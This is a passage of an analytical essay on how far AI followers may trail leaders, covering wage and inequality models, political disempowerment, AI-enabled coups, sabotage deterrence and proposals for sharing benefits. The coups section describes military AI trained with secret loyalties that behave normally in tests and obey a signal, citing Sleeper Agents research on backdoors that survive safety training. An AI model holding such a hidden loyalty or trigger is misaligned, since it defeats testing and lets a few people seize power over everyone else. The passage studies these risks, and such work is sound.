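We can convert these lags into capability ratios by measuring capability as the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates from AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The table uses the formula for converting a time lag into a ratio. The last column shows the ratios if progress became ten times faster than a doubling every four months while the lag stayed the same.

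| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 89 days | Ratio if it doubles every 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (best open model, December 2026) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 200 |
| 4 months (Epoch, early 2026) | 2 | 2.6 | 1,000 |
| 177 days (best American open model, December 2026) | 2.7 | 4 | 24,000 |
| 7 months (upper estimate for hacking) | 3.4 | 5.3 | 185,000 |

At the current pace, followers' AI can do tasks between a fifth and three fifths as long as the leaders' AI can. A firm could often work around this disadvantage by dividing a long task into shorter ones. At ten times the pace, the same four-month lag would leave a follower with AI that can do an hour's work when the leader's can do about half a year's full-time work. But the lag would shrink if followers shared in the discoveries behind the faster pace, as Kokotajlo realised.

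The doubling time is uncertain. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated it at about eight months for hacking tasks. At that rate, a four-month lag would mean a ratio of only 1.4. Newer models have since outpaced that estimate, which suggests that any single column of the table can quickly go out of date.

Task length is also only a proxy for what people care about. Suppose a task is a series of steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step wrong 1 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. A model that makes half as many mistakes has an even chance of finishing 138. Its time horizon is twice as long, though its accuracy on each step is only 99.5 percent instead of 99. The two models are practically the same for translating a short email, but the better one may be the first that is any use for running a laboratory overnight.

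The tasks behind these estimates also have clear goals, and most involve software. Nobody knows whether a model that can do programming tasks twice as long is twice as good at persuading voters or planning a war. A ratio of 1,000 would reflect a dramatic change, but the leader wouldn't necessarily be 1,000 times as powerful.

### How unevenly people use it

OpenAI reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, about one person in seven. Few technologies have spread so far within four years of their release, and by this measure the gains from AI look much more widely shared than confined to a few people. But Comin and Mestieri found in their history of technology that countries can get an invention sooner than before and still fall behind in how much they use it.

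Microsoft estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the richer Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. Six months earlier, the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 percent. The gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but the North's rate remained about 1.75 times the South's.

Figures on how much people use AI show larger differences between countries than counts of users do. In 2025 Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of population, while India's was about 0.27 times, so use per working-age person was roughly 17 times higher in Singapore. These figures cover only one company's product, and people in India may prefer a cheaper one.

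Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 55 percent of large firms and 17 percent of small ones used AI in 2025. A year earlier the figures were 41 and 11 percent, so small firms were catching up in relative terms. The share of firms using AI ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to about 5 percent in Romania, even though firms in both countries could buy the same models at the same time.

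None of these surveys separates firms that occasionally draft a letter with a chatbot from those that have reorganised their work around AI. The figure of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users also combines light and heavy use, and many of those users probably ask it only a few questions a week. At Anthropic, Claude leads a quarter of the research. Access to a similar model doesn't give other firms and individuals the staff, data and computing power to use it that way.

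## Work, income and political power of those left behind, in studies since 2023

AI could change people's lives a great deal even if they hardly use it. The two oldest expectations about those left behind by a Singularity are nearly opposite: Gregory Benford thought most of them would barely notice, while Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that machines would take over more and more skilled jobs until true technological unemployment arrived. Benford could be right if the leading group went away and left everyone else their land, tools and customers. If it stayed and sold what its machines produced, other people would have to compete with those machines, and economists have tried to work out what those people would earn.

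### Trade with a far more productive group

A leader and a person left behind can both gain from trade however far ahead the leader is, according to the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo published in 1817. Suppose the leader's machine can write 1,000 pages of code or bake 100 loaves in an hour, while the person can write one page or bake one loaf. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to bake a loaf it could write ten pages, while the person could write only one. If they trade at five pages per loaf, the person gets five pages for an hour's work instead of one, and the leader gives up five pages for a loaf instead of ten.

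Under the principle, trading is guaranteed only to be no worse than not trading. A leader with plenty of machines will use some to bake, so the price settles at ten pages of code per loaf. Restrepo (2025) notes in *We Won't be Missed* that Ricardo's theory predicts this when one partner is large enough to make both goods. An hour's work now earns the person ten pages, which is excellent for anyone who needs code, but it still buys only one loaf, as it would have without the leader.

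The outlook for workers is worse once we count the cost of ingredients. Suppose a loaf sells for $2, half for flour and fuel and half for the work of a baker, who makes 20 loaves an hour and so earns $20. A machine then does the baker's work for one cent a loaf. The price falls to $1.01 and the baker's pay falls to 20 cents an hour, so the baker must work about five hours to buy a loaf. If the leader also wants the wheat fields for solar panels and the fuel for its computers, flour and fuel might rise to $3 a loaf, and buying one would take about 15 hours of work.

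A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because she has only so many hours and nobody can copy her. An AI company can run another copy of its AI, so a secretary can't charge more than that copy costs. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin discuss the hope that an AI would trade with people, as we might with ants, because it would have better uses for its own time. People might then have something to sell, but at a price too low to live on.

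Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He notes that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but it didn't pay for their feed. People replaced by machines could face the same problem, but unlike horses, they can own shares in the companies that make the machines and vote for a government that would support them.

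### Wages when machines learn every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as many small tasks that need different amounts of computing. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount, and that amount rises at a constant percentage rate. Output needs all the tasks, so machines that take over some of them can make people more valuable at the rest. Machines eventually do everything unless there is an endless supply of harder tasks, in which case some work always remains for people.

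But people can lose their scarcity while machines are still unable to do everything. In the model, this happens when

share of tasks machines can do = K/(K + L)

K is the amount of capital, such as computers, robots and buildings, and L is the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the turning point comes when machines can do 10/11, or about 91 percent, of tasks. The wage rises almost sevenfold until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, because the few tasks left to people limit total output. After that, people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and by the time machines can do 91 percent, the wage has fallen about 85 percent from its peak, back to its level before any automation. Years of rising wages would therefore be no evidence that automation was safe for workers.

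Korinek and Suh also simulated four futures in which people save and invest in more capital.

| Scenario | Tasks machines can do | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Keep rising | Grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Growth reaches 18 percent a year |
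| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Takes off earlier |
| Bout of automation | Many very soon, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Grows throughout |

With the paper's initial values, the wage in both AGI scenarios ends 64 percent below its starting level. The 18 percent growth rate depends on the assumption that capital can produce half its own value each year without people. If it could produce only 30 percent, the same equations would give 8 percent growth.

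When Korinek and Suh assume that AI also speeds up research, making everything in the economy more productive, wages recover after the collapse and can rise without limit, although labour's share of income keeps falling. The outlook is worse when they instead assume that output needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of that resource, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. They expect both effects to matter but didn't build a model that combines them.

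People could also decide to keep some jobs for humans, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. If there were enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages would keep growing, but society would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation could have produced. A country that did this would probably fall behind countries that automated those jobs.

### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo was more optimistic about wages but equally pessimistic about labour's share of income. He assumed that computers can do any valuable work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Some work is a "bottleneck", meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy production, logistics and science are likely examples. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. People may keep other work, such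 as crafts or live performance, for themselves.

In either case, the price of computing limits what people can earn. If it costs $3 an hour to run a computer that can replace a translator, nobody will pay a translator more than $3 an hour. People can still do jobs that computers don't do, but only because they accept wages too low to make automation worthwhile. Adding computers raises output but not wages. If computers could do 99 times as much work as all humans together, labour's share of income would be at most 1 percent.

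Labour's share of income could take a while to shrink that far. Restrepo cites an estimate that all the world's computers can perform 10^21 operations per second, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains can do 80,000 times as much as the computers. Computing power would have to double more than 16 times to match the brains, and then another six to seven times to bring labour's share down to 1 percent. The comparison is very rough, since an AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

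He thinks total wages wouldn't fall, because people could ignore AI. Suppose a representative group of workers set up a zone without it and produced what they had produced before. If the AI economy paid them less than that, they would do better in the zone, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least as much. This is an economic version of Benford's expectation that people would carry on much as usual.

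Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two use different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AI has workers but no capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages never fall below what people could earn without capital. But today's workers earn more than that because they have machines, so their wages can still fall. In the simulation, full automation roughly triples the yearly return on capital, so people in the zone would have to pay about three times as much to rent their tools.

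Restrepo accepts that his argument also fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Even then, he says, wages and rents together would not fall, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Humanity as a whole does own them, but people left behind may own no land, and those who are tenants would lose from higher rents.

A person's wage may also fall suddenly when someone automates the last task that person's skills are good for. This can happen if computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting only for better software. If computing power is scarce, people have time to move to other tasks as machines take over their current ones.

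### Who owns the machines

If most income goes to capital, it matters a great deal who owns it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich tend to get ever richer because they save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when rich people bought more capital, its return fell and workers' wages rose. This correction to inequality disappears if robots can use the hammers.

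Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If nobody earned wages and all wealth brought the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth, and more unequal than income in any country on record. They expect income to become even more unequal than that, because poorer people's wealth is often a house, which won't produce much more in an automated economy. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Many fast-growing AI companies aren't open to ordinary investors.

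Small differences in growth rates would then compound. If one family's capital grows by 18 percent a year and another's by 15, the ratio of the first family's fortune to the second's will increase 13-fold within a century.

Owning enough shares would still protect people's income. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the wage falls from 1.4 to 0.5 units, but the yearly return on capital after wear and tear rises from about 6 to 40 percent. On those numbers, a household would break even if it owned about 58 percent of the average amount of capital. The median American family had less than a fifth of the average family's wealth in 2022, so it would lose a little over 40 percent of its income at first. A family with no savings would lose 64 percent.

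Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have plenty of workers who become much more productive when foreign machines and methods arrive, but this advantage disappears if machines don't need workers. Natural resources would help only a little, because their owners receive about 5 percent of the world's income. Trammell and Patel may exaggerate what would be lost. They say the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, but this pattern is clear only from around the 1990s.

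One early response, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), examines two claims, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. Albrecht complained that he kept losing track of the argument's parts, which include how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who earns higher returns. These parts are separate. Even if machines replaced all workers, inequality would stop growing, though at a very high level, if small savers earned the same returns as billionaires and saved the same share of their income.

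Trammell and Patel later clarified that people might still work under what they call full automation, and that wages might even be very high. Their prediction is about shares of income. A person could be much richer than today and still own a vanishingly small share of the world's wealth. That would matter most when buying things in fixed supply, such as land or political influence.

### What had happened by 2026

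Little of this had begun by 2026. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 update found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment in this young group was 19 percent below that of its peers. Beginners often do the routine work that AI learns first, so this could be an early sign of wider job losses. The decline could also stay limited to beginners if firms mainly need fewer trainees.

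Capital's share of income has risen a little. Trammell and Patel put it at up to 44 percent in American business outside farming, compared with 20 to 40 percent in rich countries historically. The share for the whole American economy is lower and has changed less. These shares are all very far from 100 percent, but they can't rule out a later collapse in wages, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise until shortly before they fall.

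### Rulers who no longer need their people

People who lose their wages may also lose their political influence. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future government funded by AI with one funded by oil. A government that depends on taxing workers has a selfish reason to keep them educated and healthy, because they then produce more and pay more tax. An oil-rich government can neglect its people and still collect its revenue. Drago and Laine think AI would create the same incentive to neglect people on a much larger scale, since it could replace workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers at once.

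Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over about two centuries and found in 2011 that becoming dependent on oil or minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway, the usual example of a country that avoided the harm, was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it saved much of the money for all its citizens. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes.

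Norway is also a weak test because its government still needs its people, most of whom work and pay taxes. Qatar is a better test because its rulers get their income largely from gas and could manage without taxing their citizens. They still give citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs. But nearly nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners, who get much less. So rulers may share with people they don't need, but perhaps only with those they regard as their own. If one company or country pulled ahead, most of humanity would be in the foreigners' position.

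In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that companies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. If AI replaced people as workers, officials and artists, these institutions could drift away from what people want without anyone planning it. Their leaders might lose control too, because a company that let AI make all its decisions could outcompete one whose managers insisted on understanding its decisions.

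Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that people can have power because they can destroy things, not only because they are useful, and that AI may put dangerous weapons within reach of many more people. A member of Kulveit's team objected, in a comment on the essay, that engineered diseases kill humans but don't hurt a state that runs on computers. If the threat did work, rulers would have a reason to want fewer people walking around freely. The objection is strong for a state that has automated almost everything, but rulers still have something to fear as long as they can catch a disease themselves.

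The same comment suggests that AI's owners may not stay rich. New kinds of capital would appear quickly, and AIs would be better than people at judging which to buy. If AIs could own property, the human share might shrink towards zero, including that of the people who were once ahead.

People don't have to be useful to vote. Retired people do little paid work and no army needs them, but democracies spend heavily on their pensions and medical care. Younger voters may accept this partly because they expect to grow old, while the owners of AI have no reason to expect to become poor. A vote also helps only citizens of the leading country, since someone in Kenya can't vote on what an American AI company does. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats AI breaking democratic institutions as a tail risk, unlikely but very bad, and thinks AI could instead bring abundance and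 unprecedented freedom.

### How a few people could seize a state

Voting protects people only while elections still decide who rules. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, every coup has needed many people's cooperation. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader whose robot soldiers obeyed only him wouldn't face such a refusal.

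Davidson has described three ways to seize power: conspirators could take over a country's existing forces, a private group could build its own robot army, or an elected leader could use AI to remove the limits on his power. Forethought considers the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to try. An elected leader would probably have the easiest start, since he already commands officials and police and could replace them with AI one department at a time. Conspirators would face armies that are still made up almost entirely of people, and a private group would have to build its robot army without anybody noticing.

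Davidson and his co-authors worry particularly about secret loyalties. The head of an AI project might train a military system to behave normally in every test and to obey him when he gave a signal. Some evidence suggests such a loyalty could be hard to remove. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that they had trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. But a fixed trigger is far simpler than a loyalty that depends on detecting the right moment for a coup.

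The plotters would also benefit from having abilities nobody else had. If the army, the courts and rival companies all had similar AI, they could use it to look for secret loyalties and defend themselves. A lead of a few months might be enough to prevent that. Such a coup could succeed even if rivals abroad were only weeks behind, and citizens of the leading country could lose all their power to whoever controlled its AI.

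### What would depend on the leaders' goals

Some of these effects don't depend on what the leaders want. If machines can do all the work and anyone can hire them, employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs. Strikes would lose their force for the same reason. Leaders with almost any ambitious project would also want more energy and raw materials, so people who had to buy or rent these would probably pay more.

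How much of the Earth the leaders would take is harder to predict. They would probably start by using its existing mines, factories and power lines, and whether the people living nearby kept enough farmland might depend on how much delay the leaders would accept. Leaders that could build in space might eventually leave the Earth alone, because nearly all of the sun's energy misses it.

Helping everyone else would become very cheap. At Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18 percent a year, output would increase a hundredfold in about 28 years, and one percent of it would then equal everything the world produced at the start. Even slightly generous leaders might be willing to give that much away. But indifferent leaders would lose nothing by refusing because, as Restrepo puts it, they would not miss the people who stopped working.

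Competition could make it more expensive for a leader to give away output. In Korinek and Suh's model, a leader that gave away 1 percent of its output by investing less would grow by 17.5 percent a year instead of 18. After 28 years, it would be about 11 percent smaller than an otherwise identical rival, which might matter if the two were close to war. But the model's economy consumes 44 percent of its output, so the leader could instead pay for the gift by consuming a little less, without falling behind.

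## Resistance by those behind and proposals to narrow the gap, 2020 to 2026

People who expect to be left behind could try to stop the leader before the gap opens, or persuade it to share while it still needs their cooperation. Since 2020, researchers and companies have proposed several ways to do this, while the American government has adopted a policy that widens the gap on purpose.

### Deterrence by sabotage

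In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence undisturbed. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the machine, and the machine itself might threaten them if it did not. Other states would therefore sabotage the project first, by corrupting its training runs, attacking its computers or, at worst, bombing its data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. The three men called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction.

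The nuclear comparison is loose because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before its rival has done anything to it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They add that sabotage can deter even if the victim can't identify the saboteur, because a state may hesitate to start a project it expects somebody to wreck.

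MAIM can work only if rivals see the project coming, can damage it, and have enough time to do so.

The hardest part of resisting may be detecting that a rival is about to become dominant. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warned that a state could miss the signs, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack for no reason. American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by about four years, even though a bomb project needs uranium and a test site. A company could automate its research inside a data centre it already owns, and the building would look the same from a satellite. Spies would learn more than satellites, and Hendrycks and Khoja think most laboratories have remarkably lax security.

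Rivals would also have to agree on what they were looking for. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is a huge number of AIs designing the next generation without human help. But laboratories automate their research gradually, so a rival would have to decide whether to act at 50, 90 or 100 percent automation and guess the current figure from outside. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

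Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the project could be damaged because the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Within days of the original proposal, RAND, an American research institute that advises the government, published a sceptical response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre also wouldn't destroy the model if its owner kept a copy elsewhere.

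*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like an escalation. But laboratories need strong security to stop criminals from stealing their models, and a rival can't easily tell whether a new security measure is meant to stop thieves or saboteurs.

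How long rivals have to react depends on the speed of the takeoff. The researcher David Abecassis argued that AI might go from automating its own research to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised nearly the opposite doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They questioned whether the United States or China could get a decisive advantage at all, since the two are probably only months apart. These objections can't both be right about the same takeoff, but MAIM does need a takeoff slow enough for rivals to interrupt and fast enough to frighten them into trying.

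### Whether the threat would change anyone's mind

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that MAIM would deter a determined state, because giving up an AI project costs about as much as having someone wreck it. A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let W be what a state gains if it races and wins, V what it keeps if it settles for ordinary AI, q the chance that rivals stop it, and E any extra damage they do beyond ruining the project. If a state that is stopped gets nothing from its project, racing pays when

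(1 − q) × W − q × E > V

If complying means losing everything, racing is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success, unless rivals would also do extra damage. But Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to threaten only especially risky work, such as fully automated research, so a state that complied would keep most of its AI industry. Suppose complying is worth 1 to that state and winning the race is worth 10. Racing is still the better choice unless rivals have at least a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If they would also do extra damage worth 10, a 45 percent chance is enough to deter it. So the threat must either be almost certain to work or involve something much worse than a ruined data centre, and threatening that much damage could start a war.

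Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that frightened states would spy on each other and plan sabotage even without MAIM. They recommend starting with mild interference, talking continually about what each side won't tolerate, and eventually inspecting each other's data centres. These measures would be better than states panicking in secret. But they also hope that sabotage will become more acceptable internationally, which would make it easier for a government to attack on weak evidence.

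Mazarr proposes almost the reverse. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each hides, disperses and protects its own. The United States would also keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and would prepare its hospitals, power grids and other essential systems for attacks by smaller groups. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), likewise proposes making the AI industry more resilient so that an all-out race is less likely to end in war.

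Mazarr's plan suits a takeoff that lasts many years. A promise not to attack probably wouldn't restrain a government that became convinced its rival would be unbeatable within months. Mazarr gives some evidence that China is far from believing this. According to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and care as much about using AI widely as about having the best model.

Neither strategy offers much to most countries. China might be able to sabotage an American project, but Kenya could not. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Even a successful threat would keep the leader from pulling away but would not give anybody else better AI.

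### What peaceful proposals would narrow

Other proposals would need the leader's consent but would not involve threats. They differ in which gap they would narrow and in how easily the leader could withdraw that consent.

| Proposal | Gap it narrows | Main cost | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing model weights | Ability | Spreads dangerous abilities too | Nobody, for models already published |
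| Sharing profits | Income | Leaves ability and power where they are | A leader that courts can't force to pay |
| A joint international project | Power | Slower decisions, and fewer independent rivals | The country that hosts it |
| Slowing the frontier | Ability, if followers keep moving | Delays benefits as well as dangers | Any leader that speeds up again |

Publishing weights is the only one of these proposals that companies have carried out on a large scale, and it has kept followers within months of the leaders. Mark Zuckerberg's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), the best-known case for it, argued that open models keep power from collecting in a few companies. It added that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, which could steal them. Openness also protects against the secret loyalties that could help someone seize a state, because outsiders can study a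 published model and run their own copy to look for plots.

The case against publication is strongest for abilities that let a few people do enormous harm. Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a model to try to start an epidemic. A model with a million users would have about ten such people, while a version restricted to 1,000 users would have a 1% chance of including even one, before any vetting. Giving the same model to more well-intentioned people wouldn't fully compensate, because a disease spreads faster than people can produce and distribute a vaccine.

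But restricting access leaves a different risk. In an invented example, if three companies controlled the only powerful AI and each had a 1 percent chance per year of using it to seize power, the combined chance would be about 3 percent a year, or 26 percent over a decade. Nobody knows the real numbers. Reasonable people can disagree about restricting access because those who worry more about a dictator than a lone terrorist will want many copies of the AI rather than few.

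Part of this conflict might go away if developers could remove only the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a far more capable model might work out what the filter had removed. Hacking is harder to separate, because the ability to find mistakes in software is useful for both repairing and attacking it.

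A developer could also publish its models late. If capability doubles every four months, a one-year delay would leave the public with an eighth of the leader's capability. That might be acceptable for writing software, and the delay would give defenders a year to prepare, but it would put anyone trying to resist the leader at a serious disadvantage.

### The Windfall Clause and benefit sharing

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed *The Windfall Clause*, a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. They suggested that companies sign before anyone knows which of them will make such profits. Each would then have only a small chance of having to pay, so signing would cost its shareholders little and might earn it some goodwill.

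Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. The table applies these rates to a world that produces $120 trillion a year and has 8.2 billion people.

| Company's profit as a share of world output | Yearly profit | Yearly payment | Payment per person |
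|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $120 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 percent | $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | $1.30 |
| 5 percent | $6 trillion | $970 billion | $118 |
| 20 percent | $24 trillion | $8.2 trillion | About $1,000 |

Anthropic's entire revenue in the summer of 2026, about $65 billion a year, was well below the first threshold. The $1,000 a year in the last row would more than double the income of many of the world's poorest people, but would be far too little for an unemployed German to live on. A company that grew as fast as Davidson imagined could also reinvest nearly everything and report little profit, and if it became more powerful than the courts, nobody could make it pay.

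No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI came close in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it dropped the caps and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company. The non-profit benefits much sooner under this arrangement, but would receive a smaller share if OpenAI became enormously successful. *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, proposed that the United States tax large companies and private land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. That would help Americans replaced by machines, but not people in other countries.

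A country could buy some ability by spending its share on chips, but the leader might refuse to sell them. Giving followers computing power in their own territory would be more reliable than paying them an allowance or giving them an account with the leader's AI service, which the leader could quickly close.

### A joint international project

A joint project is meant to narrow the gap in power by giving more countries a vote on what the leader does. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have proposed modelling one on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964, and the United States held 61 percent at first. Members' shares depended on how much they used the satellites, so the American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s as other countries used them more.

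Intelsat shows that a leader may accept partners and later give up its majority. But the United States gained customers and influence by sharing satellites, without risking its military superiority. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network in 1971. If China did the same with AI, there would be two large races instead of many small ones.

Votes would also give members little power if the host country could send soldiers into the data centre. Members would have real power only if they controlled something the project couldn't run without, such as chipmaking machines or parts of a digital key that must be complete before anyone can use the model. But then any one of them might be able to block decisions that nearly everyone else wanted.

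### Slowing the frontier

In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments move much more slowly than AI. He compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. In July employees of AI companies asked in a letter for frontier development to slow down. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

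Slowing the frontier helps followers catch up only if they slow down by a smaller proportion. If a leader doubles its capability every four months, a follower four months behind is half as capable. If the leader pauses for six weeks and the follower doesn't, the lag falls to about two and a half months and the leader is about 1.5 times as capable. If everyone works at half speed instead, the leader stays twice as capable and the lag eventually doubles to eight months. Followers would be no closer to catching up, though they would have longer to adjust their laws and schools.

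An agreement between the leading companies could even protect their position by letting them keep newcomers out. The benefits of better AI, including any new medicines, would also come later. Those who want a slower pace think it is worth these drawbacks because a serious mistake could be permanent. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

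### Export controls on chips

The United States has been trying to slow China's progress in AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". A month later the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them.

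Defenders of the controls generally think it matters who is ahead, not that a wide gap is good in itself. In a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and noted that its government is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state. He listed AI companies, including by implication his own, as the next danger after authoritarian governments. Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors can't get chips, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

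Amodei gave another argument for democracies staying ahead in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). If they are far enough ahead, they can use part of their lead to understand and test their models, whereas two countries that are nearly level may be afraid to stop. This is a good argument if the leader does use the lead that way. By the same logic, a follower that trusted the leader to slow down would have less reason to hurry.

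Amodei argued that because AI can help build smarter AI, a temporary lead might become a durable one. He meant this as a reason to keep China behind. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the same sentence to explain why states can't ignore a rival's lead, since a government that believes Amodei's argument and finds itself behind has strong reason to consider sabotage.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends combining controls at the frontier with more sales of American AI to the rest of the world. It warns that other countries will otherwise gradually narrow the gap. Customers would gain capability but become more dependent on American suppliers.

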